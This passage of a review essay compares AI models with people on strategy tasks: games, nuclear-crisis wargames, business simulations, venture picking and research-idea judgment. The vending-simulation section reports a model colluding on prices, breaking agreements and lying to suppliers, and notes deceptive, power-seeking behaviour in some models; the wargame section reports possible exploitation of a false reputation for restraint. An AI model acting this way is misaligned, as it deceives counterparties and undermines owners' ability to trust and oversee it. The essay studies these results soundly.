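People adjusted to the second bot, but the models mostly didn't. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, accounts for about half of the models' deficit. People still fell far short of what a player who knew the second bot's rule could expect, which was to finish about 30 wins ahead over 50 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people responded strongly to the chance of another round, while the models' average cooperation rate hardly changed. Individual models differed widely, with Claude 3.5 cooperating almost every time in these sessions and DeepSeek-R1 almost never.

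The clearest human advantage in these comparisons is in noticing what an opponent is doing and changing course, a skill strategists need. But the models tested are about two years old.

### Games without instructions

A strategist entering a new market has to learn how it works while competing in it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests a simple version of this skill. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting and watching what changes. When the foundation introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1 percent.

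By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79 percent on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the apparent human advantage in learning unfamiliar games therefore disappeared in eight months. The chess and poker results above come from models released before this improvement, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

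### Simulated crises

Military planners use wargames, in which players act out a conflict, to explore situations they hope to avoid. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. Over two rounds, each team chose from a total of 21 possible actions. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of the same kind.

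GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-3.5 was the least capable of the three models and the most willing to fire on Chinese vessels. The simulated discussions were also strangely harmonious, and describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

This test measured how closely the models agreed with the experts, and its designers made sure that no action was best, so it can't show whether the models or the experts chose better. It also asked the models to imitate a human team rather than find the best response.

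Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games between different models, Claude won all 6 without a deadline and 2 of 6 with one, while GPT-5.2 lost all 4 without a deadline and won 6 of 8 with one. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, and Gemini cited that reputation when it predicted a conventional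 attack. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random-accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation.

The game's rules gave territory each turn to the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap, so a player who made concessions would usually lose ground. The lack of concessions may therefore reflect the rules as much as the models. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which makes the effect of deadlines hard to isolate, and 21 games is a small sample.

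Some of Payne's measurements, such as how accurately the models predicted their opponents' next moves, don't depend on how winning is defined. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The games also show that a model's behavior in one setting may not carry over to another, which matters to anyone who might rely on its advice. But the simulation had no human players, so the results can't show whether people would have judged the crises better.

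### What games leave out

Real-world strategy has no fixed rules, no final score and no opportunity to play millions of times. The lack of repetition is a serious limit for systems like Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues restrict their claim about practical uses to problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately, and their own simulator handles millions of moves a second. Nobody can simulate a rival laboratory that well. However, a laboratory director can't practice against her rival millions of times either. Language models also need less practice at any particular game than systems like Ataraxos do, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show.

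Even in games, it is hard to judge who is ahead. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) examined eight strategy games and found that the current score was misleading about long-term value in 8 to 68 percent of the pairs of positions compared, depending on the game. A player who has invested heavily may look weak for many turns. Players can see who was right when the game ends, but a company's strategy may never get such a test. Business simulations, which are scored in money, do provide one.

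The best reason for caution in applying results from games to real strategy is that real competition has no fixed rules. A competitor can lobby for a new law or buy a company's main supplier, and no list of legal moves would have included either. ARC-AGI-3 requires players to discover the rules, but not to deal with rivals who change them.

### The blind spot in Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that self-play had not eliminated gross errors even in Go, where fixed rules, a clear winner and easy repetition should make this possible. The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured.

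An attacking program won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent until shortly before it lost a ring of its stones.

Apart from one trick, the attacking program was so weak that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the program's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since used the trick against several leading programs.

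Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **Training on examples of the trap.** KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but a retrained one won 56 percent of games against a May 2024 version that examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** The final defender beat all the earlier attackers at normal search settings. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move.
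- **A different kind of neural network.** It fell for the same sort of trap.

The defenses made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. According to Tseng and colleagues, people can easily teach novices to avoid the trap, but programs that had seen many examples of it still failed on slight variations.

This is the most encouraging result from games for the fifth premise, that decisions are better or safer with a person involved. A person who would lose every normal game to KataGo can still see that the ring is in danger. But to help, the person would have to recognize the rare position in which KataGo is wrong and leave its other moves alone. Human–computer chess teams also faced this problem.

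## Business decisions and running a business

Tests of AI in business range from predicting which product will raise the most money to running a shop with real customers. AI has beaten people at prediction but has done worse than people at writing plans and managing a company's finances. However, most tests in which AI runs a company include no people for comparison.

### Picking ventures on Kickstarter

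Investors and product committees have to choose among proposals before anyone knows which will succeed. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this skill on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to fund proposed products. They chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the language models' training data ended and were still raising money at the end of October 2025. They publicly archived every prediction before anyone knew the outcomes.

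An AI first condensed each campaign into about 500 words on the product, the team and the risks, leaving out the project's name and the money it had raised so far. A model then read two of these summaries, wrote an analysis and named the project it expected to raise more. It compared every pair of projects twice, reversing the order the second time, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. Projects that won more comparisons ranked higher.

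Csaszar and colleagues gave the same summaries to two groups of people. They paid 346 managers, recruited online, to compare three pairs of projects each, and combined these judgments into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without AI or search engines.

| | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by their top five, as a share of the most possible |
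|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and averages 0 if one of them is random. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual places. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 means that the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 6 places. The best investor's was about 9, and a random order's would be about 12. The 30 projects also form 435 different pairs. Gemini put about 344 of them in the right order and the best investor about 291. (The paper's introduction credits the best investor with only 60 percent of pairs, but the figure in its detailed results is 67.)

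Gemini's lead over the best investor is uncertain. The p-value for the gap is 0.063, just short of the usual standard for significance, and Gemini was the best of about 20 models, so some of its score is probably luck. The mean correlation across 19 models is more informative. It was 0.51, so even a typical model did slightly better than the best of the three investors.

The managers did much better when their picks were judged by money raised. Five projects raised nearly 90 percent of everything pledged, so a judge who found those five would do well on this measure even after misranking the others. The managers' top five raised 85 percent of the most that any five projects raised, about as much as the best models' picks. A fund that wanted only the biggest winners would have gained little by replacing these managers with AI, although with so few big winners, one or two lucky picks could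 explain the managers' result.

Some of the conditions favored the models. Each investor sorted 30 pages once, while a model made 870 separate comparisons. The researchers chose this procedure partly because ranking a long list directly is error-prone. People might also have done better if they had seen the pictures that Kickstarter's users see.

The outcome is also narrow, because pledges arrive within weeks and measure how much the public wants a product, not whether the team can deliver it or make a profit. Models are trained on a great deal of writing by consumers, which should help them predict what consumers will like. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 new projects, the strongest models again did well, with somewhat lower correlations. No people took part in the repeat, so the comparison with people depends on the first 30 projects. The comparison is still some evidence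 against Marc Andreessen's view that AI lacks the taste to pick the best companies, though a venture investor has to predict much further ahead.

### Writing plans for executives

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, got nearly the opposite result. They recruited 47 people with experience in European business, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. The questions cover finance, marketing, product and general business. Each describes a situation in about 200 words and states a goal, and the answer has to be a full plan. A good plan for a personnel decision in Germany, for example, might need to include consulting the works council, which represents employees.

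Each author also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts, who didn't know which model had written each answer, checked it against the list and scored it from 1 to 5 on domain knowledge, fit with local rules, reasoning, communication and practicality. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 on these scores and met at least 60 percent of the checklist. For 33 of the questions, the author also wrote an ideal answer, which two other experts graded blind.

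| | Questions solved | Average score out of 5 | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 37.8% |

Most of the gap between the experts and Fable 5 comes from the checklist. On the general scores, the experts led by only 0.19 points out of 5. Each expert had written the checklist for their own answer, so they were unlikely to miss much on it. A fairer test would use answers from a second expert who hadn't seen the checklist.

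Arnal and colleagues also kept only questions that AI found hard. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each draft question, and another model graded the answer. If Haiku met more than 60 percent of the checklist on average, the author had to rewrite the question or the checklist, which took an average of about 30 attempts. This filter keeps points that people learn only from experience, but also points that few other experts would have thought of. The 57 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often Fable 5 would satisfy an executive with an ordinary question.

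Graders who compared all the answers blind ranked the human one first 74 percent of the time, which is better evidence for the experts. But the graders had just used the checklist, so their preferences weren't fully independent of it. They also often disagreed, and the reported correlation between them implies that two graders would rank a pair of models' answers in the same order only about two-thirds of the time.

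EuroExec is scored by agreement, and people don't always outperform AI on tests of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used evidence from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and reported that models could already generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But judging a pitch requires much less local knowledge than planning a reorganization in Germany.

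The Kickstarter and EuroExec results can both be right because people had different advantages in the two tests. On Kickstarter, everyone read the same 500 words about an unfamiliar product, and the answer depended on what thousands of strangers would do. In EuroExec, the authors had worked on the cases and knew which details had mattered. A plan can also fail because of one missing step, while choosing between two projects requires only a rough sense of which is more appealing.

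If experience of the case explains the experts' lead, a company could narrow that lead by giving an AI access to its records and the relevant law. Arnal and colleagues gave the models no files or tools, so the models could not look up German employment rules. The test therefore does not show how much of the experts' advantage comes from knowledge an AI could acquire and how much from skill in using that knowledge.

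### Moving money into a new business

A chief executive has to live with the results of earlier decisions. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested this with Back Bay Battery, a business-school teaching simulation in which the player manages a battery maker for up to eight years. At first, an established type of battery brings in about 80 percent of revenue and a new type brings in the rest. Foreign competitors hurt the old business around the fourth year, but the new technology needs several years of research before many customers want it. A player who ignores the new technology ends up with a shrinking company, while one who spends too much on it too early can run out of money or get fired.

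Allen and McDonald renamed the company and its products so that models could not recall advice about the simulation. This precaution was necessary because four of six models could explain how to win when asked about the simulation by its real name. None could under the new name.

Several models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, outscored the average of 249 MBA students playing for the first time. Stronger models from later that year, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students' average. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to make good profits from the old batteries while neglecting the new ones. In one explanation, GPT-5 recommended pausing all research on the new technology because it would take too long to pay off.

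Whether that was bad judgment depends partly on the goal. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, but the instructions didn't specify what to maximize. A model that optimized for profit could do well on that measure and badly on the other two. The students weren't given a goal either, but they were taking a course on how new technologies displace old ones, which probably alerted them to the danger.

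Allen and McDonald therefore ran the models again with instructions that emphasized the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still trailed the earlier models' original scores, so a misunderstood goal explains only part of their weakness. o3-mini did much worse with the new instructions because it neglected the old business and got fired. A few words of instruction, which a person had to choose, heavily affected how well a model balanced the two businesses.

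Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar caution in another test, in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*. In each of 13 scenarios, a model acts as chief executive and weighs conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing before deciding how much capital to move between business units. In one scenario, the market for a new platform is growing quickly, but the company has only about eight months of cash. Marketing wants to move 20 to 25 percent of the company's capital, while finance warns that a large shift could alarm lenders. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12 percent and scored 85 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly followed marketing's advice, moved 21 percent and scored 54.

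In another scenario, the company has spent several rounds building up a unit whose market then shrinks by 35 percent. Claude moved only 3 percent of the capital and scored 35, while Qwen-Plus moved 22 percent and scored 88. Across all 65 plans, the most common error was moving too little capital, with 21 cases. Only five plans broke the rules of the exercise.

These results are weak evidence about current AI, since all five models were small or old and each tried each scenario only once. They also don't show that people would do better, because no executives took the test and the designers' own rules determined how bold a plan should be. The designers drew on McKinsey research which found that companies that moved the most capital between units created more value than companies that moved less. Executives at the companies that moved less may have made the same mistake as the models.

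### Running a company for 500 days

Csaszar and colleagues recount that in 1943 Alan Turing told Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that he would be satisfied with building a mediocre brain, like that of the president of AT&T, rather than a powerful one. Researchers have now built several simulations to test whether AI can do a company president's job.

In *CEO-Bench* (2026), Chen, Narasimhan and Liu gave AI agents $1 million to run a fictional software company for 500 days. The agents set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. They had to use sales records, cancellations and social media to work out how much customers would pay and how satisfied they were. Each of the 16 models had three attempts.

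| | Cash after 500 days, best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed strategy | $15.8 million | |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

The other 12 models all finished with less than they started with, and four of them went bankrupt every time. The best agents did sophisticated analysis. Fable 5, for instance, wrote a program that forecast its cash under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. But the best agents were also unreliable. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through its best run, then lost almost all of it.

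The fixed strategy kept prices constant, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. It was consistent, like the formulas that outperformed Meehl's clinicians. But Chen and colleagues found it by trying many versions in the same simulator and keeping the best, which the models had no chance to do. A model's loss to this strategy therefore doesn't show that it has worse judgment than an executive who takes over an unfamiliar company.

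The scaffold also mattered a lot. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds their developers sell, than in the researchers' own minimal scaffold. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions meant for software engineering led the agents to take fewer steps per simulated day. Poor results in such a simulation may therefore reflect a scaffold designed for other work.

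Unlike *CEO-Bench*, the similar test in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) included human players. Two senior finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14, managed a simulated company's money using the same tools as the AI agents. Both kept the company going to the end, and their score was $152.2 million. The best of 11 models scored $78.8 million, and the company survived in only 16 percent of the AI runs.

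This is the clearest human win in these business simulations, because both sides faced the same situation and the result was measured in money. But two people are a very small sample, and the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, is much smaller than the leading models. The test dates from March 2026, before any of the three models that made money in *CEO-Bench* were released.

### Adapting to competitors

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better on *CEO-Bench* when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, but almost any manager would make more money without one, so this doesn't prove that models are bad at responding to competitors. The simulated competitor was also just a formula that raised customers' expectations, partly in response to the agent's own improvements. Dai and colleagues cite Allen and McDonald's work as evidence that models struggle with competitive response, but the simulation used in that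 work, Back Bay Battery, has no live rivals.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. Eight companies, each run by a different model, compete for the same customers for 500 simulated days. Each company starts with $500,000, and all the models can change their prices and spending every seven days. The researchers also reran the market with one model at a time replaced by a fixed rule, to measure how each model affected everyone else.

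GPT-6 Astra had the highest average gain, about $117,000, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max with $8,000. The fixed rule lost $47,000 on average but did better than the other five models. Claude Sonnet 5 lost $314,000. About two-thirds of the companies lost money.

GPT-5.6 Sol beat the fixed rule in this test but not in *CEO-Bench*, so such comparisons depend on both the model and how well the rule suits the market. Astra's result is more informative about adaptation, because Astra made money against seven other AI companies that were also adjusting their strategies. It never went bankrupt in 24 attempts. Yan and colleagues noticed that it repeatedly cut back on unused stock and capacity.

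When Sol replaced the rule, the other seven companies together lost an average of $221,000 more, while their combined results improved by $350,000 with Astra in the market. Sol took more customers from them, whereas with Astra they cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue. Some models also responded to each other in costly ways. For example, Doubao Seed 1.8, which finished last, copied DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes cut its own further. These explanations are tentative, and most of the effects between pairs of companies varied a lot from run to run.

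In *FM-Bench* (2026), an agent manages a sports club against rivals with the same budget, trading players, negotiating contracts and investing in young talent over roughly 340 to 400 decisions. Every model reached the end, while simple scripted strategies failed in 7 of 9 runs. Together with Astra's result, this suggests that the best models no longer routinely fail against competitors. Neither test included human managers, so neither can show whether people adapt better, as they did against older models in rock-paper-scissors.

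### Vending machines and real shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run businesses, began with a simulated vending machine. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version has an agent run the machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Each model's score is its average over five runs. Andon Labs has estimated that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, but it calculated that figure rather than measuring how a person performed.

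In another version, several agents compete and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

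Some of this profit came from conduct that would endanger a real company. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States, and a supplier who discovers a lie can refuse to deal with the company again. Price-fixing and lying look like good strategy in a simulation that ends after a year and counts only money. An owner would have to judge whether the profit justified the risks.

More capable models don't always behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on earlier Claude models that had shown deceptive and power-seeking behavior, but that Fable 5 partly returned to that behavior. Andon Labs thinks models learn such behavior when training rewards it, and then produce justifications for it.

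Real shops provide a check on the simulations. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic chose a shop as a simple first test of whether AI could manage a business for weeks without help. The shop lost money at first because of discounts and other errors, according to a blog post by IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor.

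By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven AI-run vending machines and more than 500 users. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) gives the machines' total sales as just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, and notes that this is not profit. The company has since moved on to larger businesses. An agent called Luna manages a store with human employees and a three-year lease, and another, called Mona, works in Sweden. Distill Intelligence, a website that tracks news about AI companies, reports that Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (a few thousand dollars) and lost money on a publicity event.

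Without figures for rent, wages and stock, we can't tell from these sales whether either agent runs its business well. A shop can sell a lot by charging too little, as Project Vend's early discounts showed. It would be more useful to compare each agent's profits with those of similar shops under human managers over at least a year.

Even good profits might not persuade owners to hand over control. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay introducing a journal's special issue, distinguishes the strategic tasks AI can perform from the discretion companies give it. How much discretion it gets also depends on whether people can check its work and on who governs it. An agent may be capable enough to run a shop but still be a poor choice to run one alone if it breaks 11 agreements in a year.

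### Advice to owners and managers

Most companies use AI as an adviser, so its value depends on what people do with the advice. The Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division summarizes an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim in which managers evaluated strategic options under time pressure. With AI's help, they considered more factors, but they felt more overloaded and felt less ownership of the decision, and their predictions did not improve.

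Bad advice can also be persuasive. Allen and McDonald describe a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation on a case that required them to combine messy information about a particular company. Yet graders gave their write-ups higher marks for quality.

Otis and colleagues tested whether AI advice helps small businesses by giving some owners in Kenya a mentor, based on GPT-4, that they could consult over WhatsApp. The mentor made no difference on average. Owners who had been doing well improved their results, while those who had been struggling did worse.

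One explanation is that successful owners were better at recognizing which suggestions suited their business. That would support the division-of-labor claim, since the same AI would be more useful to people with better judgment. Another is that struggling owners asked about harder problems, which GPT-4 couldn't answer well or which they didn't have the money to fix. In that case a better model or a loan might help them more than better judgment would. A trial could help separate the two explanations by giving owners a current model and recording which suggestions they followed and which they rejected.

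## Proposing and ranking research ideas

A laboratory director who asks an AI for project ideas still has to pick out the good ones, just as the Kenyan business owners had to pick out the good advice from their AI mentor. Proposing ideas and ranking them are different skills, and an AI could be much better at one than the other. Researchers often test both skills on AI research, where many projects need only a computer and produce results within weeks.

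### AI ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers with ideas from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each idea had to be a new method of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as reducing social bias or writing code. The researchers had ten days and spent about five and a half hours on average. Each earned $300, plus another $1,000 if their idea was among the five rated best.

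For each topic, the program found related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. It ranked these by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the ideas, both human and AI, in the same style so that the writing would not reveal their source.

Next, 79 researchers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84, a gap of just under half a standard deviation. The gap was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for AI ideas and 4.68 for human ideas.

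The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43 percent of those they had worked on. The reviewers also barely agreed with one another. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Reviewers of finished papers at two AI conferences agreed 66 and 72 percent of the time on the same measure.

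### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 other researchers carry out some of these ideas. Each received one at random, without knowing its source, and could adjust the experiments but not the core method. They tried 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spent an average of 103 hours on each and wrote short papers about the results. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers blind.

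| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas after execution | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas had led on paper but finished slightly behind. With one average score per project, the human ideas' final lead was not significant, so it is unclear whether they were better. Luck may also explain part of the AI ideas' drop, because these 24 ideas had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness on paper, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study.

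Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work and paid little attention to the experimental design. Carrying out the ideas exposed more problems. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic grading instead to save time and money. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

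The study also provides a rare check on expert opinion, because experts scored each idea both as a proposal and after execution. The correlation between the two overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. These estimates are imprecise, with only about 20 projects of each kind, but they provide no evidence that experts could tell from a proposal how good the finished project would be.

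### Ideas from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from mid-2024, and nobody appears to have repeated either study on that scale with a 2026 model. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead examines whether AI ideas as a group are distributed like the ideas in published papers. A model can produce good individual ideas but still repeat the same few, as the near-duplicates in the first study showed.

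Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, mainly tested how well AI judges proposals, but they also made small comparisons of the proposals themselves. In December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals in the project selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety research. The selectors did not know that an AI had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Baig and colleagues had picked the two from 40 candidates, so even the better result depended partly on human selection.

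In a later comparison, proposals from Claude Opus 4.6 beat paraphrased human ones about half the time. But the judges agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result would probably have been even regardless of the proposals' quality.

Ten safety researchers also scored 135 Opus 4.6 proposals that had passed heavy filtering, using a scale of 1 to 5 on which 2 meant weak for a human and 3 meant typical of a junior researcher. The average was 2.5, and 14 percent of the scores were 4 or 5. The researchers knew that an AI had written the proposals, which may have lowered the scores. Together, these results suggest that AI can produce a proposal worth a researcher's time, though it did not do so consistently in early 2026.

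### Predicting which idea works better

A director would like to know whether a project will succeed before paying for it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind of prediction in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question described two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules. The judge had to predict which method would win on more of a given set of benchmarks, and the predictions were scored against results in conference papers.

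Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarizing earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea that appeared after the model's training data ended. They also recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair.

| Judge | Number of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
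| Trained AI system | 1,585 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 without the extra training | 1,585 | 52% |
| Trained AI system | 45 | 64% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 49% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight | 45 | 60% |

On the 45 shared pairs, the AI system was right 29 times and the experts' majority vote 22 times. A lead of seven pairs could be luck. It is more striking that the experts did no better than chance, even though most had published on the topic.

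Individual experts matched the majority of their group 75 percent of the time, while five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time. The experts therefore seem to have shared some opinions, but those opinions did not help them predict results.

Other leading models, including OpenAI's o3, scored about the same as GPT-4.1 did before its extra training. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, but they counted a model's answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25 percent under that rule. The untrained models may therefore have had some skill that their inconsistent answers hid.

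The trained system did not appear to rely on picking the newer idea, a shortcut that would often work because papers rarely report that their own method lost. It was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas did not lead it to pick them, though it was slightly more likely to pick longer, more complicated ideas.

Wen and colleagues also tested it on 33 pairs based on the projects from the execution study, whose results had never appeared online. It was right on about 21 of them. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so if most of the new ideas failed, always picking the existing method might have done as well.

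These results weaken the training argument for the third premise, that judgment will be the last gap to close because success is hard to check. Published papers supplied thousands of checkable outcomes, and training on them raised accuracy by 25 points. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that similarly trained small models match or beat leading general models. Its data also come from NLP benchmarks, and it does not show that such a model would help researchers choose projects.

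Prediction may be harder in fields with less tidy results. The New York Times (2026) described SCORE, a project that examined hundreds of studies and repeated many of them in the hope of giving scientific findings something like a credit score. Brian Nosek, one of its leaders, said AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but was not accurate enough to use on its own. Being accurate enough to use alone is a higher standard than outperforming the experts in Wen and colleagues' study.

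### TASTE: agreement with safety researchers

Many questions in AI safety have no benchmark that could settle them. TASTE is therefore an agreement-scored test, which measures how often a model prefers the same proposal as an experienced safety researcher. Baig and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They took 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship and had Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated them. After adding some questions of their own and discarding weak ones, they kept 45.
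2. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals. AI graders and an AI agent, with some human guidance, reduced these to three, partly by favoring those that resembled the human proposals.
3. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Working alone, they had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals.
4. Pairs of researchers spent another hour on each batch discussing their disagreements, then revised their scores.
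5. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and that researcher's preference counted as the right answer.

Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent for strongly confident judgments after discussion, and to an estimated 77 percent on the final 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues had to estimate the last figure by combining scores from different people, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83 percent.

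Baig and colleagues had a model classify the disagreements in the recorded discussions. Although this was a test of taste, the largest group, 23 percent, came from different predictions about matters such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17 percent came from someone misreading a proposal.

| | Agreement with the researcher who set the answer |
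|---|---|
| Other safety researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |
| Average of all 19 models | 52% |

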